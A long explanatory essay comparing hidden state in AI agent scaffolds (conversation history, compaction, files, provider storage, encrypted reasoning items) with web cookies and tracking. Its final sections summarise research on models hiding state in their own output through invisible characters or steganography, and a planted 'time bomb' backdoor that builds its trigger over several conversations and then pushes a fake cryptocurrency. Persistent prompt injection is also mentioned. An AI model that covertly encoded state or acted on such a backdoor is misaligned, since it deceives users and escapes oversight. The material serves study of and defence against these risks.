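# Hidden state in AI agent systems and what web tracking teaches about removing it

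## What "stateless" means on the web and in a language model

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. In each call, the model receives a text, produces a text and keeps neither. The software around the model still carries information from one call to the next by copying earlier outputs into later inputs and by leaving files and summaries behind. Hidden state is information carried over in this way that nobody has declared. It matters when people treat calls or working sessions as independent, for instance when one model call checks the work of another, or when a user deletes a conversation and expects its contents to be gone.

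The web has an older version of the problem. Its protocol also handles each request independently, but advertisers learned to track individual browsers from site to site. Browser makers and researchers have spent about three decades finding, separating and deleting the state that made this possible. How much of their work could apply to agents depends on how similar the two systems are, starting with what each keeps between requests.

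### Requests that stand alone

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) describes HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, as "a stateless application-level protocol". This means that a recipient can understand each request in isolation, and that the connection on which a request arrives does not affect its meaning. A server must not assume that two requests on one connection come from the same browser unless the connection is secured and specific to that browser. Many systems depend on this rule because it lets operators spread requests over several servers and reuse connections between them.

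Statelessness was a problem for anyone who wanted to sell things on the web. David Kristol, who co-edited the first cookie standards, explains in *HTTP Cookies* (2001) that a server treated every request as though it were the first from that client, so a shop could not keep track of a shopping basket. Developers had only poor workarounds. They could write the basket's contents into the page's address or into hidden form fields, but then clicking the Back button restored an earlier page and lost whatever the shopper had added since. Users could also edit those values and send them back. Recognising shoppers by network address was unreliable too, because everyone behind a shared proxy looked like one person, and a customer whose internet provider issued a new address for each connection looked like several.

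Lou Montulli, a programmer at the browser company Netscape, designed the fix in 1994. He first called it a "persistent client state object" (Taipei Times, 2001), and then a cookie. The server adds a short value to its response, and the browser stores the value and sends it back unchanged with every later request to the same server. In an example from *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the server issues a sixteen-character session identifier named SID, and the browser returns it. The browser does not interpret the string. The server commonly uses it as a key to look up a record of its own, such as the basket.

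Kristol describes the arrangement as an implied contract in which the client saves the server's state and returns it on the next visit. HTTP itself did not change. Each request still contains everything the server needs to interpret it, but part of that content now comes from an earlier response. A stateless protocol can therefore support a conversation that depends on earlier exchanges, provided that one party keeps sending the saved state back to the other.

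### How the cookie became a tracking device

Netscape could have given every browser one permanent number. Johnson's *The Magic Cookie* says Montulli and his colleagues rejected that idea because sites could then have combined their records to reconstruct a person's browsing. A cookie was supposed to go only to the server that had set it, so a shop and a newspaper would identify the same visitor by unrelated values.

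Embedded content undid the separation between sites. A newspaper's page can include an image from an advertiser's server, which the browser fetches with an ordinary HTTP request. The advertiser's response can set a cookie. When the same person later opens a shop's page with an image from the same advertiser, the browser returns that cookie, and the advertiser learns that one browser visited both pages. This is called a third-party cookie, and the person may never have visited the advertiser's site or heard of the company. Johnson reports that advertising networks, led by the startup DoubleClick, adopted the technique within about a year of the cookie's general acceptance, at first to avoid counting the same viewer twice and later to target advertisements.

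According to Kristol, the group writing the cookie standard discovered this in February 1996. The standard they published a year later told browsers to refuse third-party cookies, at least by default, but browser makers left them on. Montulli was a member of the group, yet *Lou Montulli the man who invented the browser cookie* (2019) reports that in 1996 he alone decided that Netscape's browser would not block third-party cookies by default. He also told Johnson that he was shocked when he came across DoubleClick's method in the late 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Kristol's dates.

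Most browsers now limit third-party cookies in some way. The Internet Engineering Steering Group approved a successor to Barth's standard in December 2025 (*Protocol Action*, 2025). Its current text, *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), recommends a policy "as restrictive as compatibility constraints permit". It adds that limits on cookies cannot be sufficient on their own, because sites have other ways to track users. For example, Barth noted in 2011 that two cooperating servers can pass identifying information to each other inside web addresses, without a cookie.

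### The model call as a function

A language model is stateless, like HTTP. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) represents a call as f(p) → a, where p is the prompt, or input text, and a is the answer. The call does not change the model's parameters, and no other variable records what happened. If a second request depends on the first, its prompt must include whatever information it needs from the first. All the text a model receives in one call is its context.

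During a call, the model computes large numbers of intermediate values, called activations, as it reads the context and writes its answer. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes these as "implicit memory" and notes that systems typically discard them once the computation ends. (In the rest of this text, "implicit memory" instead means state that a model places in its own output and recovers when that output comes back.) Some providers keep part of the computation for opening text that many calls share, which reduces the work of repeat calls without adding anything to the context. "Stateless" describes what an answer depends on, so a call is still stateless if the answer depends on p alone, even though the provider's hardware may retain a good deal.

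According to Anthropic's documentation, the interface for its Claude models is stateless, so developers must send the full conversation with each request. To continue a conversation, a developer adds the model's last response to the list of messages and sends the longer list. The developer can also add lines the model never produced and present them as its own, and the model has no record to check them against. Anthropic also offers a test version of threads, which keep the conversation on its servers so that each request contains only the new messages.

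### How a loop remembers

The scaffold is the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and decides what to feed back. Van Duijn and colleagues call it the harness and define an agent as the model plus this code. In the simplest design, the scaffold appends each output to a history and sends the whole history with the next call. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, points out that the user sees a message go in and a message come out, while the system actually takes a message and a history and returns a response and an updated history. The client software handles this feedback out of the user's sight.

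Written generally, the loop is

(state, input) → (state, output).

The scaffold joins the state s and the new input x into a prompt p, the model computes a = f(p), and the scaffold stores p and a together as the new state. The function f stays the same between rounds, but the second output depends on the first input because the second prompt includes that input and the model's answer to it.

A toy case makes the point without any language model. Let f count the lines of text it receives and write down the number. Give it the single line "tick" three times, separately, and it answers 1 each time. Now put it in a loop that keeps the history:

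| Round | Text that f receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tick | 1 |
| 2 | tick, 1, tick | 3 |
| 3 | tick, 1, tick, 3, tick | 5 |

The user typed the same word each time and got three different answers. The function still keeps nothing between calls, but the loop has become a counter. Whether a system "has memory" therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, and a guarantee about f does not cover the loop. Emptying the history between rounds returns the answers to 1, provided the loop keeps nothing else.

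Coding agents work this way. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) explains that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026), its scaffold appends the output of every command to the conversation and resends the full history on each round. OpenAI's interface has an option for referring back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use it, so that customers who forbid OpenAI to retain their data can still use the agent. In 1994, Netscape was building a shop for the telephone company MCI, which similarly did not want its servers to hold half-finished transactions, so there too the client had to keep all the state.

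### Three calls and a file

A session is one run of an agent, after which its conversation is supposed to be gone. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a script that converts prices to euros and mentions that the accountant wants halves rounded up.

In call 1, the context holds the scaffold's instructions and the user's request. The model outputs a command to create a file, prices.py, containing the code and the comment "round halves up, accountant's rule". The scaffold creates the file. In call 2, the context holds everything from call 1, plus the model's output and a confirmation that the file exists. The model replies that the script is ready but warns that it does not handle refunds, which appear as negative prices. The user closes the session, and the scaffold deletes the conversation.

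The next day the user opens a new session and asks the assistant to add Swiss francs to prices.py. The scaffold attaches the file to the request and makes call 3.

| Item | When the session ended | In call 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's first request | Deleted | Absent, though the accountant's rule survives in the comment |
| The model's output in call 1 | Deleted as a message | The code and comment return as the file's text |
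| The confirmation that the file exists | Deleted | Absent |
| The warning about refunds | Deleted | Absent |
| The file prices.py | Kept | Returns whole |

Call 3 is as stateless as the other two. Its output depends only on its context, but that context includes text the model wrote the day before. Reingestion is the return of a model's earlier output as part of a later input. A carrier is whatever holds the information in between, such as the file in this example, a summary or a cache. Ending the session removed one carrier, the conversation, but left the file. The user wanted to keep the code and probably never thought about the comment. The warning about refunds, which would have been useful, was lost.

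The model acts like a web server that issues a cookie, and the scaffold acts like the browser that stores the cookie and sends it back. This comparison is an inference from how the two systems are built, not an experimental result, and it is inexact. A cookie has a scope and often an expiry date, both enforced by the browser, but an ordinary file has neither unless the operator sets them up. The browser also treats a cookie's value as a meaningless string, while a model reads the file, so any sentence in it may affect what the model does next.

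### Two senses of "stateless"

The literature on web privacy also uses "stateless" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with the first. A stateless protocol keeps nothing from one request to the next. Stateless tracking, more often called fingerprinting, recognises a browser by its characteristics without storing anything on it. The tracker still keeps records on its own server, so "stateless" describes only the user's device, where there is nothing to find or delete. The shops that tried to recognise customers by network address were attempting a crude form of fingerprinting.

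A stateless protocol does not protect against stateless tracking, because someone can still match self-contained requests from different days if they look enough alike. When a vendor calls a model interface stateless, it means the word in the protocol sense, that the next call will not draw on this one unless the client supplies the text. The term does not cover what the client stores or what anyone could infer from the calls themselves.

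### Declared memory and hidden persistence

Most state that outlives a request is kept on purpose. Memory is declared when the system's makers document it and let the people affected inspect and delete it. Anthropic's threads are an example of declared memory. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Hidden persistence is state that outlives a request without being declared.

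Hidden persistence can be accidental. Kristol warns about proxies that save copies of web pages for several users at once. Caching and cookies are each reasonable, but if a shop lets such a proxy store a page together with its cookie, the proxy can give one customer's cookie to the next. The accountant's rule in prices.py is a harmless example of accidental persistence. Hidden persistence can also be deliberate, as with the invisible images that advertisers placed on pages purely to set cookies, or a tracker that restores an identifier after the user has deleted it. The equivalent in an agent would be a model that places information in its output for a later call to read.

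The line between declared and hidden state is less firm than the definitions suggest, because documented state is still hidden in practice if nobody reads the documentation. Cookies had a public specification from early on, but in 1995 Paul Burchard objected in a mailing-list debate to putting a shopping basket in one. He complained, in a passage Andreessen (1995) quotes in a reply, that shoppers can see what is in a real basket at any time but cannot see a value in the headers of a request. Kristol cites a 2001 measurement in which users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies over more than a billion page views. He offers several explanations, including that people did not know cookies existed.

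Asking the agent is no substitute for inspecting the system. Waites built a scaffold that performs compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. In a test, he had the scaffold compact the conversation after a single message, then asked the agent whether compaction had happened. The agent said no. It described the summary in its context accurately but mistook it for a briefing that the system supplies at the start of a conversation. When Waites had the scaffold add a count of compactions to the context, the same model answered correctly. The model could report only what its context contained, and nothing there showed that the context had been rewritten until the scaffold added the count.

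## Where an agent system keeps state between model calls

A scaffold builds the context for each call from the conversation so far and whatever it fetches from files, databases and the provider's servers. Each of those places can carry state between calls. Keeping two sessions independent requires knowing what each place holds and which ones the scaffold reads, because stored text affects an answer only if something reads it back.

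### What survives and what returns

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, put this distinction into a formal model. Their subject is an attack in which someone plants text during one session so that it takes effect in a later one, but the model describes harmless leftovers just as well. P is the persistent state, meaning everything that can outlast a session: memories, workspace files, search indexes, databases and the records of connected applications. Leaving out the subscripts for session and step, the system reads some part of P at each step and then assembles the context:

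p = Access(P)

C = A(I, H, p, q)

The procedure A combines the developer's instructions I, the current session's history H, and the current input q into the context C. Lowercase p is only the part of the prompt retrieved from storage.

The model's answer depends on C, and C depends on P only through p. Two systems with different files but the same I, H, p and q produce the same context, so a file does not affect the answer merely by surviving between calls. If the user with the price script had opened the new session to ask for a packing list, the accountant's rule would still have been on the disk but would not have affected the answer.

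Agents differ in whether a record that outlasts its session can feed back into a model's context. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, analysed the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. One of them, SWE-agent, saves a record of each run that no later run reads. Codex CLI also saves a record of each session, but a background process extracts memories from recent records and merges them, and these memories can then enter a context.

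Access can be unconditional, as when the scaffold loads a file at the start of every session, or conditional, as when the model must first run a search or open a file. Xie and colleagues measured the difference on a test agent with a memory, a workspace and a set of tools. They planted text in one session, ended it, discarded the conversation and began a second session with only the stored state left. Text that the agent loads by default reached the new context every time, which is close to true by definition. Text that the agent had to retrieve got there about half the time. Of all the failures to reach the context, 79.4% happened because the agent never ran a retrieval. A tester who opens one fresh session and sees no trace of earlier work therefore cannot conclude that the store is empty. (Whether the text changes behaviour once it arrives is a separate measurement.)

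### The conversation and its summaries

The conversation is the most obvious place to keep state, and agents differ in how much of it they keep and how much they send to the model. In Rombaut's sample, mini-swe-agent sends the entire history with every call. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and SWE-agent keep the raw history but send a filtered version. OpenHands keeps every event and marks which ones not to send to the model, whereas Aider overwrites old messages with a summary. Agentless has no conversation. Each call is a single exchange, and results pass from one stage to the next as files.

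Long conversations need compaction because a model accepts a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This limit is the context window. Answers also tend to get worse as the input grows, so many agents compact well before they reach it. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the procedure in Codex and report that most popular agents follow the same loop:

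1. The scaffold starts with the system prompt (its standing instructions) and descriptions of the available tools, and adds the user's message.
2. Before each model call, it compares the size of everything accumulated with a threshold set somewhat below the context window.
3. If the total is over the threshold, the scaffold sends the whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it.
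4. The summary replaces the history.
5. The scaffold makes the intended call, adds the response and any tool results, and returns to step 2 until the model stops asking for tools.

Suppose Codex reads a faulty file, chooses and applies a fix, then runs the tests, and their output is long enough to trigger compaction. If the resulting summary omits the test failures, the agent may leave the bug half repaired. If it omits the decision about the fix, the agent may lose track of what it has already done.

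The next compaction does not go back to the original messages. With H₁ for the first stretch of conversation and H₂ for the second:

S₁ = Compact(H₁)

S₂ = Compact(S₁ + H₂)

H₁ is not an input to the second summary, so a detail missing from S₁ cannot reappear in S₂ unless H₂ also contains it. Each round can only lose more of the original. The scaffold could avoid this by summarising the full stored transcript every time, but that is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that for a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, one pass with Claude Fable 5 costs $13, and writing the summary alone takes about 26 minutes. Deployed agents therefore carry the summary forward and leave the transcript unused in storage.

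Their paper also describes the loss mathematically. A compactor takes a conversation and writes a message of at most B bits. A question arrives afterwards, and the answer has to come from the message alone. This is the same task as one-way communication, in which Alice holds the conversation, Bob holds the question, and Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing what he will ask. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest B that keeps the error below a given level equals the length of the shortest message Alice can send for that level. Known limits on communication therefore apply to compaction, however the summarising instruction is worded.

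Deployed systems can fall well short of the limit. The same researchers put 15,000 items into a context, told Anthropic's compaction service that they would later ask only whether a given item was in the set, and then did so. The error rate was close to that of guessing, and much higher than that of a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this task, of the same size. In a control experiment, they traced the errors to compaction. Long lists are about the hardest material to summarize in prose, so the result is weak evidence of how much of an ordinary conversation survives compaction.

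This kind of loss is also an unreliable way to delete information, because nobody chooses which details are lost and the agent can recover a detail by reopening the file it came from.

Rombaut found seven strategies among the 13 agents. Agentless needs none of them, and Gemini CLI is listed under two because it adds a check to the usual summary.

| Strategy | Agents | What happens to older text |
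|---|---|---|
| None | mini-swe-agent | It stays until the context overflows and the agent crashes |
| Truncation by rule | SWE-agent, DARS-Agent | The scaffold drops older tool results |
| Structural isolation | Prometheus, AutoCodeRover | Separate histories for parts of the task, or caps on searches and results, limit how much builds up |
| Selection within a budget | Moatless Tools | The scaffold fills a token budget, most recent text first |
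| Summary at a threshold | Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode | A model's summary takes its place |
| Summary with a check | Gemini CLI | The model also looks for important omissions |
| Summary at the model's request | Cline | The model can decide when to summarise |

Truncation and selection mostly keep or drop existing text, whereas summarizing produces new text that a model writes and a model then reads, so it is itself a form of reingestion. In Cline, the model can choose when to summarize and how to word the summary.

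A plain-text summary can be inspected, but some summaries are encrypted. Tirmazi and colleagues describe Codex's compaction as identical for every model. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, reports instead that with OpenAI's own hosted models, Codex calls a service on OpenAI's servers and receives an encrypted item, which it sends back with later requests without reading it. Vercel, whose gateway forwards such requests, also documents that Codex calls this service automatically. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the service returns all the user's messages followed by one encrypted item. Compaction through this service therefore leaves the user's messages intact but loses information from the model's replies and the tool results.

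The encrypted item can contain more than a summary. If a developer adds tools partway through a conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction stores the tools' declarations inside the item, and they survive repeated compactions. xAI returns a similar opaque item. Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them through, has a proposal for making compaction more visible. It includes an optional field for a readable summary that should faithfully represent what the agent retained. A client that received both the summary and an encrypted item could not check one against the other.

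Some scaffolds also make a second copy of content before they compact it. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software Inspect, describes a default setting that warns a model with a memory tool to save content to memory before compaction. Details that the summary leaves out can then remain in memory.

### Files, search indexes and tool lists

Many coding agents load an instruction file at the start of each session. In OpenHands and Aider, people write these files and the agent never changes them. Cline and Gemini CLI give the model a tool for writing its own additions, which later sessions load into the system prompt. A sentence the model wrote in one session can therefore appear among the standing instructions in a later one, and it may have no label showing that the model wrote it. Cline also reads rule files written for competing tools such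 as Cursor and Windsurf, so text can pass from one product to another through a shared project folder.

The model sees the contents of an ordinary workspace file only when it or the scaffold opens the file. Files on a user's own machine stay until someone deletes them, while files in a container (a disposable, isolated environment) are lost when the container is removed. An earlier version of a deleted file could remain elsewhere. Cline, for example, records the state of the workspace after each tool action in a separate, hidden repository so that users can undo changes.

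A retrieval store is an index that the system searches for passages related to the current task. Prometheus, for example, queries a memory service first and turns to its map of the code only if that fails. OpenAI stores customers' search indexes on its servers until the customers delete them, and its data policy allows another 30 days to remove them. An old entry could also change p without anyone reading it, because if a search returns only the best few matches, an old entry that scores well pushes another one out. This is an inference from how ranked search works, and Xie and colleagues did not test it.

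The list of tools is an easily overlooked form of memory, since it enters the context at every call. The scaffold sends the model each tool's name, description and parameters. The tool's developer, which may be an outside company, writes the description. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. In the version of MCP released on 28 July 2026, a server attaches a cache lifetime to its tool list so that clients can reuse it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client that reuses the list may keep showing the model a description that the server has since changed.

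### Conversations that the provider keeps

As with Anthropic's threads, a client can leave the history with OpenAI. OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, and a later request can refer to it by its identifier. It also offers conversation objects, which last until the customer deletes them. According to OpenAI's reference page *WebSocket events*, the service puts the stored items before the new input and stores the new exchange afterwards. In the formal model, this makes H, which should vanish with the session, part of P. The client's code may contain only an identifier and the latest message.

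Customers can turn storage off for single responses. Some have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI treats every response request as if storage were off. OpenAI lists conversation objects and search indexes as ineligible for zero retention, so they can keep their contents even for customers with the agreement.

Providers also keep records that don't return to any context. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days. It may also keep cached computations for up to 24 hours, which matter mainly where customers share a cache. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a newer safety system in which automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, while the text itself stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a limited signal, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Earlier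 calls could then affect whether a customer keeps access to a model even if no text from those calls enters a later context, and the formula for C has no term for that effect.

A client that stores every message still does not have the whole context. Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, notes that providers insert role markers, tool definitions and sometimes search results that never appear in the client's list of messages. He argues that the client and the provider are in effect synchronizing two copies of one state, with no good way to detect when the copies diverge.

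### Encrypted reasoning items

The encrypted reasoning item is the feature of current model interfaces most similar to a cookie. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI does not show customers the raw text. When OpenAI is not allowed to store anything for the customer and the model stops midway to use a tool, the next call would otherwise have to start without the reasoning that led to the tool request.

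The solution resembles Netscape's in 1994. The service encrypts the reasoning and returns it with the tool request. The client runs the tool, then sends back the conversation, the result and the encrypted item. The service decrypts the item and can place the reasoning in the new context, where the model continues from it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* tells developers to ask for these items explicitly, but in its newer guide to conversation state, the service returns them by default. OpenAI ignores the returned items that it judges irrelevant, though with some models the developer can choose to include reasoning from all earlier turns.

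Anthropic does much the same with a field called a signature, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says the field is also used to verify that Claude produced the reasoning, and that clients need to return it only when they combine reasoning with tools. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, searched the session logs on his own computer for the reasoning and found a 600-character signature but none of its text. The user holds the state and can copy or delete it, but cannot read it.

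These encrypted items also work only within the organisation that produced them. LiteLLM, a piece of routing software that spreads requests over several accounts with model providers, did not account for this. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that first requests succeeded, but follow-up requests failed whenever the router sent them to an account in a different organisation. OpenAI returned an error saying that the organisation recorded in the encrypted content did not match. Failures increased with the number of accounts, because a follow-up request was more likely to reach the wrong one. LiteLLM fixed this by labelling each encrypted item with the deployment that had produced it and sending any request containing that item to the same deployment. The client now returns two values it has no use for, one from OpenAI and one from the router.

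A browser restricts where it sends a cookie, whereas the client may send the encrypted item anywhere and the provider's check enforces the scope. That is stronger in one respect, because a careless or dishonest client cannot bypass the check. But the boundary in this incident ran between organisations, so the customer's scaffold would have to separate users or tasks belonging to the same customer. The encrypted item also contains the record itself, while a cookie is usually a key to a record on the server.

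### Handles in place of sessions

Until July 2026, an MCP client and a tool server could open a session with a handshake, after which each HTTP request carried a session identifier in a header. The model never saw this identifier. The new version removed both the handshake and the header, the reverse of the web's move from stateless HTTP to cookies. Every request now includes its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it without shared storage. If a server needs confirmation from the user partway through a call, it returns a list of what it needs instead of holding the connection open, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached.

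Servers may still keep state. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a tool issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. For example, a shop's server might answer a request for a new basket with the handle "basket-17", which the scaffold adds to the conversation. When the user wants a kettle, the model requests the tool that adds items and passes "basket-17" as the basket. The maintainers report that this works better than session state in the transport because "the model can see the handle and thread it between tools".

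For agents, the change resolves Burchard's complaint about baskets hidden in request headers, since anyone who can read the conversation can see which handles are in use. It also brings back some weaknesses of the methods that cookies replaced, though the examples here are inferred from the design, not from tests. A compaction summary may drop the handle, leaving a record on the server that the agent can no longer find. The model may copy the handle into a file, where it outlasts the session. It may also send the handle to the wrong server, because the handle's text doesn't specify where it may be sent. The scaffold would have to supply that rule, and the server still has to check that whoever presents a handle is entitled to use it.

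### What a new session removes

Starting a new session empties H but leaves P unchanged, and the scaffold still calls Access as before. The table applies this to each carrier as agents commonly set it up, though individual products differ.

| Carrier | Who writes it | Who reads it | When it loads | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | Does a new session remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
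| Conversation history | User, model and tools | Model | Always, until compaction | The session; logs last longer | User or operator | From the context, yes; logs may stay |
| Compaction summary | Usually a model | Model | Always, once made | Until the next compaction or the session's end | User or operator if plain text; only the provider if encrypted | From the context, yes; saved copies may stay |
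| Instruction and memory files | User, model or a background process | Model | Usually at startup | Until someone edits or deletes them | User | No |
| Workspace files | User, model and tools | Model and other programs | On request | Until deletion, or until the container expires | User | No, unless the workspace goes too |
| Retrieval store | Scaffold, model or operator | Search tool, then model | On request | Until deletion | Operator | No |
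| Tool list | Tool developers, including outside companies | Model | Usually always | Until someone removes the tool; cached copies may last longer | Operator | No, it loads again |
| Provider-stored conversation | Provider's service | Model | Whenever the client refers to it | At OpenAI, 30 days for responses and no limit for conversation objects | Customer, apart from hidden parts | No, but it stays out of context if the client stops referring to it |
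| Encrypted reasoning item | Model, with encryption by the provider | Provider's service, then model | When the client returns it and the provider uses it | As long as the client keeps it and the provider accepts it | Provider only | From the context, yes; logs may keep a copy |
| Tool-server handle | Tool server | Model, then server | While it is in the conversation | As long as the server honours it | Anyone who can read the conversation | The handle, yes, unless something saved it; the server's record, no |

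The inspection column shows who can open a carrier. Someone who opens it may still miss part of what it holds, because a model's text can look ordinary and contain hidden information.

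## How a model can store state in its own output

The text a model writes for its user can hold more information than the user notices. If that text comes back in a later request, the model can read the extra information out again. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, call this ability implicit memory. (The term has other uses. In *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) it covers effects from psychology such as priming and conditioning, and in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) it means knowledge held in a model's parameters.)

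The paper's simplest demonstration is a counter. The model has instructions to do whatever the user asks, but also to add an invisible mark to each answer and to copy any marks it finds in its input. The first answer has one mark. If the user pastes that answer into a new conversation with a follow-up question, the next answer has two. Unlike the toy loop that counted "tick", this counter doesn't need a scaffold that keeps a history, because the user unknowingly carries the state from one conversation to the next.

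### The one condition

Implicit memory has one requirement, reingestion, meaning that a model's earlier output must return as input. Files, summaries and the other carriers in an agent system can bring an output back. So can an email reply that quotes the previous message, or a person who pastes an old answer into a new chat. No memory feature has to be switched on, and the provider doesn't have to store anything.

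The output is also the only place where a model can leave information for a later call. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains why with the example of a chatbot that claims to have picked a secret number. The intermediate values that a provider's hardware caches follow entirely from the text so far and the model's fixed parameters. Chance enters only through the words the model writes, so a number that it "chose" but never wrote down isn't stored anywhere. Private reasoning is also text that the model writes, so it can hold the number, but only if the provider keeps the reasoning and returns it to the model on the next turn.

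Before cookies, web shops used hidden form fields, which worked similarly to implicit memory. But the browser returned those fields automatically, and anyone could read them in the page's source. With implicit memory, whether the state gets back to the model may depend on a person's habits, and the state may be unreadable to anyone who doesn't know the encoding.

### Induced and organic forms

In the induced form, somebody plants the behaviour. They can write it into the system prompt, which the company running an application usually controls and its users usually cannot see. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. An attacker might slip such examples into the training data of a closed model, or fine-tune an open one and publish it for others to download. Fine-tuning works even if the attacker has no access to the system where the model later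 runs. Both methods make the rules for writing and reading the code available in every call, either in the prompt or in the parameters, so the output only has to contain the state itself.

In the organic form, a model would begin using its own outputs to keep state without anyone planting the behavior, because it helped with the model's work. For instance, it could help keep successive revisions of a document consistent when the model had no declared memory. Salem and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about future models and do not claim that it happens in today's. They say it could become more likely if models get better at encoding, have a better grasp of their own situation, or cooperate covertly with each other, which experimenters have so far had to arrange. They also raise a possibility they label highly speculative, that text containing induced codes could end up in training data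 and later models could learn the codes from it.

The organic form has an extra difficulty because the call that writes the state and the call that reads it must arrive at the same code without being given one and with no way to coordinate.

### Why the memory can only grow

A model call produces new text and cannot alter text that already exists. An answer that a user saved last week stays as it was, whatever the model writes today. Implicit memory is therefore append-only. The model can update its state only by putting a newer version into a newer output, and the old versions stay wherever people and programs left them. A web server has more control over its cookies, because it can replace or delete one by sending a new value under the same name. (An agent with permission to edit files could overwrite an old copy, but it would be using a tool to do so, and other copies might remain.)

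A later call may therefore receive an old version of the state, or several versions at once. If the user pastes in an answer from several conversations ago, the counter misses every conversation since then, which is why Salem and colleagues treat its count as a lower bound. Pasting in two answers together could make the count too high, because the model might add up marks that record the same conversations.

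Their main experiment uses a rule that avoids double counting. The state is a row of bits, and each bit records whether a particular condition has occurred. The model takes the carried row s and the row x of conditions it finds in the current input, and combines them by bitwise OR:

s′ = s ∨ x

A position in s′ is 1 if s, x, or both have a 1 there, so the rule never turns a 1 back into a 0.

The same operation can merge several copies of the state. For any rows a, b and c:

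a ∨ b = b ∨ a

(a ∨ b) ∨ c = a ∨ (b ∨ c)

a ∨ a = a

All three equations hold because a position in the result is 1 exactly when at least one copy has a 1 there, regardless of the order of the copies, how they are grouped or how often each appears. If t is an old version of s, every 1 in t is also in s, so combining them leaves s unchanged (s ∨ t = s).

Suppose a state has four conditions, each recorded as one digit. The first conversation meets condition 1 and produces 1000. The second starts from that answer, meets condition 3 and produces 1010. If the user pastes both answers into a third conversation, the merged state is 1010, the same as if the user had pasted only the newer one. If the user pastes only the older answer and the third conversation meets condition 4, the result is 1001. This result omits condition 3 but records nothing false, and any later conversation that receives both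 1010 and 1001 recovers the full record, 1011.

A stale copy is thus harmless when a newer one is present, and only out of date when it arrives alone. This assumes the model applies the rule correctly, which it may not. Salem and colleagues gave the model one carried row at a time, so their results don't show how well it would merge several. The memory's designer also can't use the rule to reset the state, so a bit set by mistake stays set in every later version that inherits it.

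### Capacity, detectability and robustness

An encoding for implicit memory has to hold enough information, go unnoticed and survive any changes to the text before the model reads it again. Salem and colleagues find that these requirements conflict. They discuss two broad classes of encoding, invisible characters and steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking material. The table divides steganographic encodings into two groups because they vary so much.

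| Class of encoding | Capacity | Detectability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | High; some kinds hold many bits in a few characters | Readers see nothing, but a program can look for them | Low; many systems filter them out |
| Visible patterns in the surface of the text | A few bits per sentence | A systematic pattern can be obvious to a casual reader | Falls as software or people process the text further |
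| Choices of wording or content | Usually a few bits per sentence or fewer | Can be indistinguishable from ordinary writing | Higher; in their tests, most of the information survived paraphrasing |

The encodings that are hardest to remove are also the hardest for a model to use. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a user's question and eight bits to encode in the content of its answer. A second copy of GPT-5.2 judged the answers and found all the required features in 98 of 100. When the model had to both work out the bits and encode them this way, under conditions like those of the main experiment, it got everything right in only 18% of cases. With invisible characters and the same amount of reasoning, it had produced the correct row in 65.5% of cases without earlier state and 78.7% with it, which shows that it could work out the bits.

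Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found a similar gap in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. They compared hiding a given message in a text with carrying out a computation step by step inside the hidden text. For the hidden computation, the model has to read its last hidden value, update it and hide the result while still writing a sensible answer. In one experiment, a model learned to hide given messages almost perfectly after about a hundred training steps of reinforcement learning (training by reward). On the hidden computation, it scored only 69% after 760 training steps, where guessing scores 50%. Direct training on worked examples taught some models the hidden computation, but it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as hiding a given message.

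The match with implicit memory is imperfect, because a model that updates its state between conversations can work out the new value in private reasoning. It then only has to hide that value in its output, which is the easier of the two skills.

### A backdoor spread over several conversations

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a trigger occurs. The trigger is usually a single input, so a tester who happens on it sees the behaviour at once. Salem and colleagues built a backdoor whose trigger accumulates over several conversations, which they call a time bomb. The backdoor's state has eight bits, one for each of eight signs that a business is in financial trouble, such as a net loss, a tax lien or missed payroll. The model has to recognise these signs in the user's own words, not from fixed keywords. Once all eight bits are set, the model urges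 the user to invest in a cryptocurrency invented for the test. A user might mention one problem per conversation over several weeks, so no single conversation would contain the whole trigger.

GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions for the experiment, each mentioning some or none of the signs, and then labeled which signs each question contained. The researchers paired each question with five random rows of eight bits to simulate state from earlier conversations, which gave 30,000 inputs.

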